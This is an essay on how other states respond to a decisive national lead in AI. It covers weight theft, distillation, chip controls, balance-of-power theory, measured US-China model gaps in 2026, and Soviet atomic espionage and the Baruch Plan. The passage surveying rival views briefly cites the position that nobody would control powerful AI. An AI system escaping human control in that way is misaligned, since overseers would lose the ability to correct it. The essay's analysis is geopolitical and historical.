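# How other states respond when one country leads decisively in AI: theft, technology sharing and alliances

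## What a decisive AI lead would be, and what other states could do about it

Two countries build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, credits the United States with forty notable models in 2024, China with fifteen and Europe with three. Every other government has to decide how to respond to a technology whose best versions are in other countries' data centres. Governments faced similar decisions over the atomic bomb, industrial machinery, computers, and American military primacy after the Soviet Union fell. They responded by stealing, pooling what they had, forming alliances, attaching themselves to the leading country or waiting. Which response makes sense depends a good deal on how large the lead is and whether it will last.

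### What would make a lead decisive

A decisive advantage, short for "decisive strategic advantage", is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase in the AI debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may also need to be safe from present and future attack. Russia, for example, has no decisive advantage over the United States even though it could destroy it.

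People often use "winning" in AI more loosely, to mean something less than a decisive lead, such as being first. The United States built the first atomic bomb and was the only country to have it for four years, but did not rule the world with it.

A lead measured in months is harder to judge, because its size depends on how fast capability is growing. If a follower is always six months behind and the leader's systems double in capability every year, by some measure, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lag makes them 64 times as capable.

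Being the only supplier of a technology is also different from having a decisive lead. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, but that doesn't let the Netherlands dictate terms to the world. A monopoly gives its holder leverage over buyers only while they need the product and have no substitute.

Writers who think an AI lead could become decisive describe two routes, which often run together.

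One way a small lead could become decisive is through AI research itself. In the account by Amadori and colleagues, AI systems at some point do most of the work of improving AI, so the number of human experts no longer limits the pace. If chips or energy then become the bottleneck, AI may ease that too, by speeding up chip design and production. From then on, the quality of a developer's current systems determines how fast it builds the next ones, so a small lead grows. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* is among the best-known statements of this view, thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive.

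For the argument to hold, AI must do more than help with research. The speed-up must be faster than growth in the supply of chips, which come from factories that take years to build. It must also stay inside the leading company, because a rival who copies the results gets part of the benefit, and it must continue long enough before levelling off. The follower may also be speeding up. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions that Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, say their own models already accelerate their research. This would not prevent a large gap if progress becomes very fast (the 64-fold gap above assumed equal growth on both sides), but it means the leader's advantage depends on the pace of progress rather than on being the only one to use the method.

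The military route uses AI to produce weapons or intelligence that no other state can counter. Amadori and colleagues list candidates including new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that can disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, missile defences good enough to undo mutual nuclear deterrence, and automated factories that mass-produce weapons. A nuclear-armed state would be hard to overcome, because the attacker would lose cities if its disarming strike or missile shield missed even a handful of warheads, and it cannot rehearse the whole operation beforehand. Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against such a state. Weapons also have to be built and fielded before a lead in software becomes a military advantage.

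Other researchers dispute both routes. One camp, which Amadori and colleagues label the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to automate a great deal of human work without enabling any state to prevail over all the others. Another agrees about the technology's speed and power but thinks nobody would control it, so no human would hold the advantage. Segal writes that superintelligence, AI beyond human ability in every field, is "not a given". Nobody has observed either route, so all sides are extrapolating.

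How a country would use a decisive AI lead matters as much to other states as whether it gains one. It might shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. Aschenbrenner prefers a milder course, in which a coalition of democracies makes its lead plain and then offers China and others a deal. The coalition would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI if they accepted limits on proliferation. A government has reason to wait if it expects such a deal, but to act early if it expects threats or force. Strategists disagree about whether acting early would include attacking the leader.

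### What an outsider can get hold of

"Getting the technology" can mean at least six things, and they are worth very different amounts.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without permission and retrain it to remove restrictions its maker put in. But the copy does not contain the method that produced it, so it stays as good as it was when stolen while the original developer moves ahead. Running a stolen model also takes compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI runs on). If the value of an advanced system lies in running a hundred thousand copies of it as researchers or hackers, a state with chips for a thousand copies gets only one per cent of that value. The same limits apply to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights for free.

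Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, keep their value for longer. They let an outsider get more from every chip it owns, and they help with the next model as well as the current one. They are also harder to use, because someone has to understand them, adapt them to different hardware and pay for the training run. A good laboratory may also find its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, became known for getting more out of fewer chips.

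A developer can also learn from a stronger model's outputs. In distillation, it puts a very large number of questions to the stronger model, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as a fourfold increase in chips would. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. Distillation works only if a stronger model already exists and its owner leaves the outputs accessible.

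Chips are the most general of the assets because they can train or run any model. A state can buy them, smuggle them or rent time on them in another country's data centres. But having chips doesn't give a state the knowledge to build models, and the owner of a rented data centre can cut off access. People bring knowledge that nobody has written down, including which experiments failed. By Segal's figures, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented of them. A researcher who returns home can do little at the frontier without chips.

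Most countries can use advanced AI only as paying customers. This is cheap, requires no data centre and gives them models nearly as good as the best, but it gives them no control. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Foreign customers of American models lost access in June 2026.

### The options, and what theory predicts

An outsider that wants the capability can steal it, build it alone or pool technology with others. Stealing is quick and inexpensive, but it helps only a state with the skills, suppliers and equipment to use what it takes, which scholars call absorptive capacity. If a state builds its own system, no other state can switch it off, but very few can afford to build one. Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as hoping for something narrower, a strong position in one part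 of the supply chain such as chips, data centres, energy or talent. These are middle powers, states with significant economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the leader or its main rival alone. He is not sure that full "AI sovereignty" is realistic for them. Pooling spreads the cost but requires each partner to trust the others with its knowledge.

Other states can also choose how to deal with the leader itself. Balancing means building up arms or alliances against the strongest or most threatening state; soft balancing uses diplomacy, law and economic measures instead. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side, for safety or for a share of the gains. Hedging means keeping ties with both sides so as not to depend on either, and it lasts only while both sides tolerate it. An outsider can also sabotage the leader's programme to gain time, or wait for the technology to become cheap.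 Waiting makes sense for a state that expects the gains from AI to come from using it widely rather than from inventing it. Segal says many middle powers hope this is the case.

States combine these responses. In a single year, a government can buy American models, host Chinese data centres, fund a national laboratory and run a spy in California.

Three theories of international politics can help predict which choices states will make. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, concentrated power is dangerous to every other state, regardless of who holds it or how they behave. His balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will build their own strength or ally with one another, and that those free to choose will join the weaker side. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that other states will oppose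 the leader simply because it leads.

Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). In his balance-of-threat theory, states balance against danger, which depends on a country's total power, how near it is, how well its forces suit attack, and how aggressive its intentions look. A strong state that is far away and does not seem aggressive may provoke little resistance. Walt expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states that face a nearby threat and can find no allies. On this account, an AI leader that shared its models freely would meet less opposition than one that used the same lead to break into foreign networks.

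Randall Schweller objected that Walt had treated bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, as a kind of surrender. In "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994) he argued that states often do this without being threatened, because they want a share of the gains. His theory predicts that states will follow a leader with chips, models and investment to offer, and also a challenger that looks likely to win.

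Walt, Waltz and Schweller predict different responses in cases that could be observed. If the leader becomes more generous without losing power, Walt expects opposition to fall and Waltz expects no change. If the leader pulls further ahead and has more to offer, Schweller expects more states to join it, while Waltz expects more of them to resist. Few states allied against the United States in the years after 1991, which is harder to explain with Waltz's theory than with the other two.

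A decisive advantage would strain all of them. Balancing makes sense only while a coalition could still match the strongest state, so it has to happen before the lead becomes decisive. At that stage, though, outsiders cannot tell whether a lead of some months is about to shrink or grow out of reach. A government that takes the research route seriously therefore has reason to resist a lead that more sceptical governments consider harmless.

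### The American lead in late 2026

Testers usually state the gap between American and Chinese models in months, counting back from a Chinese model's release to when an American model first scored as well. The figures below come from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index; CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre; and the British government's AI Security Institute. Clark (2026) reports the British results in *Import AI 465*. The last row is an Epoch estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

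| Reading | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to end of 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general ability | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| British institute, via Clark, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
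| Epoch, via Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) and Claude Opus 5.5 (United States) | 6 to 7 months |

A fair reading of this evidence is that the gap is about half a year, give or take a few months. The trend is less clear. CAISI reported in the spring that the gap was widening, but The Decoder replied that Artificial Analysis's independent index showed it holding steady, and suggested that CAISI had a political agenda. The British institute found that the gap it measures in cyber was narrowing, after standing at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November Tom's Hardware, a trade publication, projected that the gap might reach nine months, because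 Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories had become harder to distil from. Nobody has yet measured such a gap.

Percentages give a quite different impression of the gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3 per cent in October. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47, which is 28 per cent lower. These percentages depend heavily on the test. If every good model scores near the top, the test will show almost no gap, whatever the real difference. Measuring the gap in months is safer, but it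 too covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one in-house.

The four-month lag of open-weight models matters most to countries other than China, because any state with enough chips can run a model close to the frontier without stealing one or asking either side for access. China supplies the strongest of these models, yet some rows of the table show China itself with a longer lag. The rows cover different periods and different models.

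The American lead in compute is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Segal's figures for May 2025 are 75 and 15 per cent, and 80,000 Hours gives a sixteenfold American advantage, so the ratio ranges from five to one to sixteen to one, depending on the date and what is counted. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors reached China illegally through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch also notes that Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which some counts of Chinese ownership leave out. Chinese production will not close the gap soon, because Epoch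 expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

China has perhaps a tenth as many chips as the United States, but its models are only half a year behind. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute gap alone should produce a lag of about 13 months. Talent and clever engineering account for some of the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic, which sells such models and wants tighter controls, gives a similar account, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If the committee is even partly right, the American lead is larger than the lag in months suggests, because part of China's position depends on access that the United States can cut off. The compute gap would also matter more if AI came to do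 its own research, since automated researchers run on chips.

No state has a decisive advantage in AI today. The United States cannot threaten China into stopping its AI programme, it is still deterred by Chinese and Russian nuclear forces, and within months anyone can download models that do much of what American companies' newest models can. Governments' responses to American AI since 2023 therefore show how states behave when one country leads by roughly half a year. States might behave differently under a larger lead, but evidence on that has to come from 1945, when only one country had the atomic bomb.

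## How the Soviet Union stole the atomic bomb, 1941 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan. Soviet designers had copied the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, using descriptions that spies had sent from the American laboratory. This is the best-known case of a rival stealing a technology that looked decisive. But the spying began before the United States had a lead to respond to, and Soviet leaders made little use of what they received for most of the war.

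### From the first report to Hiroshima

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, six physicists advising the British government, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. (Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.) The committee's report reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month that Franklin Roosevelt heard its findings and told his advisers to explore the idea, according to Stanford historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, according to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), as reviewed in The New York Review of Books. Cairncross was one of the "Cambridge Five", a group of well-placed Englishmen who spied for the Soviet Union.

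Moscow did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that needed two or three years of work could not help stop it. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and much of foreign intelligence, also suspected a trick. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to The Independent. An academic review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, gives Beria more credit. It argues from Soviet archives that he directed the atomic espionage from the beginning of the war and first drew Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. The two accounts are compatible, since Beria could have ordered his agents to collect material he did not trust.

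Another warning came in April 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear physics, and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. The Soviet government learned separately of German research. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of the work. The project stayed small. Holloway reckons that it had a thousand people or fewer in early 1945, and that in May of that year Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 for the main laboratory.

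Soviet spies were making more progress than the Soviet laboratory. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the American project mostly through Britain, because Britain and the United States had partly merged their programmes and Soviet officers had failed to recruit the Americans they wanted. The most important spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British mission. The Americans accepted Britain's word that he was trustworthy without checking it, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that later proved the best, and from August 1944 at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

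Two other sources at Los Alamos added to what Fuchs supplied. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Historians are still identifying spies in the project. The Moscow Times (2019) reported the identification of another, Oscar Seborer, whose role had remained hidden for 70 years.

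The most valuable thing they sent was the design of the plutonium bomb. In the simplest kind of atomic bomb, a gun fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. Plutonium, which a reactor makes out of ordinary uranium, won't work in a gun, because some of its atoms split spontaneously and start the reaction before the pieces have come together. Los Alamos therefore surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosives that crushed it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. The Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they learned of the problem from Fuchs, who also sent the solution. Hall sent the implosion design separately, and having two independent sources made it less likely that American counter-intelligence had planted it.

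Soviet intelligence expected an American test on 10 July 1945, and it took place on 16 July. Yet Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still felt no urgency, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) notes in an account of Holloway's research. That changed after the attack on Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

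The Soviet Union had been receiving stolen information about the bomb for nearly four years before the United States bombed Hiroshima, so the American monopoly did not cause the spying. The bombing proved that the weapon worked, that it was more destructive than Moscow had expected, and that the United States would use it. The monopoly then led the Soviet Union to spend the money needed to make use of the stolen material.

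### What Moscow wanted

Stalin worried that Washington would use the bomb to dictate the post-war settlement. Three Soviet participants in the Potsdam conference of July 1945 remembered him saying that the Soviet bomb project must speed up for this reason. He did not expect an American attack. He saw the United States demobilising and thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away. Holloway describes his policy as building a bomb as quickly as possible and, in the meantime, acting so firmly that the Americans would gain no diplomatic advantage from theirs.

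Distrust between the wartime allies mattered too, though it explains the spies' behaviour better than Stalin's. Britain and the United States shared the project with each other but kept it from the Soviet Union, which was doing most of the fighting against Germany. This gave the spies the excuse that they were "only" delivering secrets to an ally, a defence that Fortune (2023) calls misguided. Hall told the Soviet representative he met that he wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of "the position of a power subjected to blackmail" at the peace conference. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, later copied Hall's reasons from the agency's files. Fuchs had been a communist activist in Germany.

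More openness might have softened the distrust, but it probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. At Potsdam, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway thinks a franker statement would have done some good, since Stalin already knew about the project, but that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb. That fits Waltz's theory that states respond to power whatever the intentions behind it better than it fits Walt's theory that reassurance reduces resistance. But it is one historian's untested judgement about an unusually suspicious ruler. Apart from arranging talks at the United Nations, Washington and Moscow did not discuss the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, when the United States presented its Baruch Plan for international control.

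Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb design because they were under pressure to be quick and had information about it. They could also expect severe punishment if the first test failed, which gave them a personal reason to prefer a design that had already worked.

### How Kurchatov used the stolen material

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. He reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the British report was clearly the work of very good physicists. From then on he assessed what the agents delivered and helped decide what to ask them for. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes this as a cycle of collection, analysis and evaluation. In April 1945, for example, Moscow cabled its New York station that Fuchs's latest information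 was "of great value", and asked for more, including whether the bomb used fast or slow neutrons.

He could not tell his colleagues where the ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists did the experiments and calculations themselves. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many scientists assumed that another secret Soviet group had already worked on the same problem, and some learned only around the end of the Soviet Union how much had come from spies. The secrecy protected the agents, and it also meant that Soviet scientists checked the stolen results without knowing it.

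Beria continued to doubt even physical evidence. When a scientist showed him a piece of plutonium and invited him to feel its warmth, he replied that someone might have heated it. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether the two had looked alike.

The stolen material was useful only because Soviet scientists could understand it. An analysis by the research organisation RAND, reported in Time, found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any other country's. In 1941, before the German invasion interrupted them, Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, close to the British figure of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, whose work also led to the British project, had published openly in 1940. Scholars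 would call this ability to use outside knowledge high absorptive capacity. A state without physicists of that quality might have been unable to judge whether the same documents were genuine.

Stolen knowledge can also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs passed on the current American idea for a hydrogen bomb, and Beria's officials set up two groups to study such a weapon. Only Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with a layered design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Neither country ever turned the idea Fuchs described into a weapon. The plutonium bomb that the Soviet Union copied had already worked, but the Americans were still guessing at how to build a hydrogen bomb, so the stolen material included their mistakes.

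### How much time the spies saved

Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Burr (2009), the editor of a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, says intelligence saved "a year or two" and cites a different passage of the same book. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that four people, Fuchs, Greenglass, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had passed on anything before he fled east in 1950, and its list of known spies did not include Hall. Its figure refers to the whole atomic programme rather than the date of the first bomb.

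The historian Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved the Soviets so much time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out how much effort they put into checking and adapting what they had stolen, and leaves open whether they saved any time at all. He agrees that the stolen information spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Estimates of the time saved therefore range from none to three years, and all of them are informed guesses about how long the Soviet programme would have taken without espionage.

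Most of the evidence suggests that a shortage of uranium was holding the Soviet project back. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an essay on American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, that the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. A Soviet team sent to Germany that spring had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, which by Kurchatov's account saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The oxide may have saved nearly as much time on that reactor as the lower estimates credit to all the spies. American troops removed another 1,000 tons from an area about to come under Soviet control.

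The discovery of very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, greatly eased the Soviet uranium shortage in 1946. In 1951, about half of the 600,000 people on the project were mining or looking for uranium, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe. Gordin concludes that the shortage of uranium, the ruined state of heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most.

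Manufacturing caused further delays. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947. Faults shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion in 1944, and the Soviets had much of what he knew by the end of the war, but they obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Good information did very little to speed up uranium enrichment.

If fuel was the constraint, the Soviets could not have used a bomb design that arrived in 1945 until 1949. That is a good argument against the largest claims for espionage, but the design also affected which fuel they needed. Khariton's team could use plutonium because it knew how to make implosion work. Without that knowledge, it would have had to invent the method itself or wait for enriched uranium and build the simpler gun-type bomb. Enriched uranium became available in 1951, the earlier of Holloway's two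 dates. Espionage therefore plausibly saved about two years, mostly by showing the Soviets which route to take.

Some of the useful information was public. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes the report as playing "a very delicate game" with openness. It left out the bomb's design but outlined the industrial effort, and Soviet engineers used it as a textbook. By then, anyone who read a newspaper also knew that a bomb was possible.

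A two-year difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb could have mattered a good deal. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, which it carried out in June 1950. Stalin had other grounds for confidence, including the communist victory in China, so the war might have come anyway. The Soviet test also helped to prompt NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. The Soviets had hoped to avoid such an increase by keeping the bomb secret. They still had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, so these political effects came from ending the American monopoly, long before the Soviet Union could match American forces.

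### What the Americans expected

American officials needed to know how long the monopoly would last, and nearly all of them overestimated it. The forecasts by named individuals below come from Gordin's essay, and those by the two intelligence bodies come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster and date | Expected first Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
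| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | About 1951 | 2 years late |
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years late |
| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | January 1951 | About 17 months late |

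The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate over time. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a CIA memorandum to Truman, described a bomb by mid-1950 as only "remotely possible", and even that date was almost a year too late. The agency repeated its forecast that the bomb would be ready in mid-1953 five days before the Soviet test, and again on 20 September 1949, after the bomb had exploded and an American weather plane had collected the radioactive dust. Truman announced the test three days later.

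The error came mainly from the CIA's estimate of Soviet uranium. Its analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and assumed that the shortage cancelled out any help from spies or captured German scientists. Better evidence came from a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole American output was three to five tons a year. In that quantity and purity, calcium had no use except making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for such a programme, and they kept the geological estimate.

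Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviet bomb would take longer, and their forecasts were less accurate. Groves knew how much industry a bomb required and, unlike most outside commentators, he knew about the uranium monopoly. He was right about the obstacles, but he did not allow for a ruler who could force a starving country to overcome them, and he seems to have ignored the spying. The historian Vince Houghton puts more weight on organisation. According to Jackson's summary of his argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, Groves had centralised intelligence on the German bomb under himself, but the intelligence effort against the Soviet Union had no comparable leadership.

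### How far the case carries over to AI

The Modern War Institute at West Point observes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb and the short American monopoly on it. The comparison can make theft look more or less useful than it would be for AI, depending on what is stolen.

A stolen copy of a model's weights is much more useful on the day of the theft than a stolen bomb design was. The Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and still needed four years, new reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers to make one. A thief who already has enough suitable chips could run a stolen model within days, and could quickly check that it was genuine by seeing whether it solved hard problems. Kurchatov had to check the stolen bomb research by repeating experiments and, finally, by testing a bomb.

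But stolen weights become outdated as their developer builds better models, whereas a bomb that could destroy a city in 1945 could still destroy one decades later, even though the Americans had built better bombs. A follower that relied on stealing weights would have to keep stealing them. The exception is a capability that stays dangerous even after newer models appear, such as finding a way into a particular kind of power station, though repairs to the power station might make it harmless.

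Algorithmic secrets are a closer match for what Fuchs supplied. The Americans built three plants to enrich uranium by three different processes, and one process proved far superior. A follower who knew which one could skip the other two. An AI developer that learned which of a rival's training experiments had failed would similarly save money and chips by not repeating them.

Chips resemble uranium in that they are physical, a few suppliers control them, and a state needs them whichever design it follows. Western governments in the 1940s restricted uranium and the equipment for processing it, much as the United States now restricts chips and the machines that make them. But uranium was scarce mainly because nobody had looked for it, and the Soviets had as much as they needed once they put enough people to work mining it in the mountains of Saxony and Central Asia. To make advanced chips,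 China needs tools that few companies can build, and extra labour is a poor substitute for them. A shortage of chips should therefore hold a follower back for longer than a shortage of uranium did.

A restriction on chips is also weaker because even a small rented or smuggled supply can immediately run some copies of a model, whereas a bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium. A chip shortage would therefore limit how much AI a follower has more than whether it has any.

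The American forecasting error could recur in AI. The CIA judged the Soviet programme by how much raw material it thought the Soviets had, and dismissed evidence that did not fit. A forecaster who judged Chinese AI by its chips alone would make a similar mistake, because Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute implies. Gordin thinks the Soviet bomb was easier to forecast, because the Americans were watching one adversary build one device they already understood. AI forecasters have to follow many secretive companies, and they do not agree on what the finished product would be.

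## What the United States offered and withheld after 1945

A leading country can protect its lead by guarding its secrets or by trying to make other countries less eager to catch up. Two American decisions in 1946 bear on whether the second approach can work. In June the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if every country accepted international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union did not accept and went on building its own bomb. In August the United States cut off Britain, its closest wartime partner, from American nuclear information, and within months Britain decided to build a bomb too.

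### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In 1944, while the bomb was still being built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate controls before an arms race began. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away suspecting Bohr was a security risk. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that the American lead would last only three or four years, a far more accurate estimate than the one General Groves gave a year later.

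In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished their report in March. They thought inspectors visiting nationally owned plants could never be sure of detecting cheating. They proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that none would hold them all if the system collapsed. If a government seized a plant, the seizure would warn the others.

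The consultants accepted that the American monopoly would end within five to twenty years anyway, and that their plan would end it sooner. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as printed by the Atomic Archive, left the timetable to negotiation. It also reassured American readers that the United States would be ahead if the plan broke down, because the bombs, factories and experienced staff would still be there during the transition, but Soviet leaders could draw the same conclusion. The consultants guessed that disclosing American theory might save a rival about a year, or perhaps no time at all, without knowing that Soviet spies had already sent home much more than theory.

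President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Under the plan in his speech of 14 June, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), countries would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and establish the punishments. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority full information on producing atomic energy only after those steps were complete.

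Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Meanwhile, two committees would work on exchanging information, including industrial methods, and on ways to police the ban.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority takes control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials, under a working system of control | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
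| American bombs go | At a stage fixed by negotiation | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| If a country cheats | Other states have warning and can respond | Swift punishment with no veto | Punishment under national law, and the veto stays |

Most other governments preferred the American version. On the day Gromyko spoke, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had all supported Baruch's approach. Countries with no bomb programme stood to be rid of a danger while giving up little. Britain could support the plan even though it had already announced plans for large plutonium reactors, because supporting international control did not commit a government to wait for it.

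### Why Moscow did not accept

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the lack of Soviet support was enough to stop the plan. Token debate continued into 1948.

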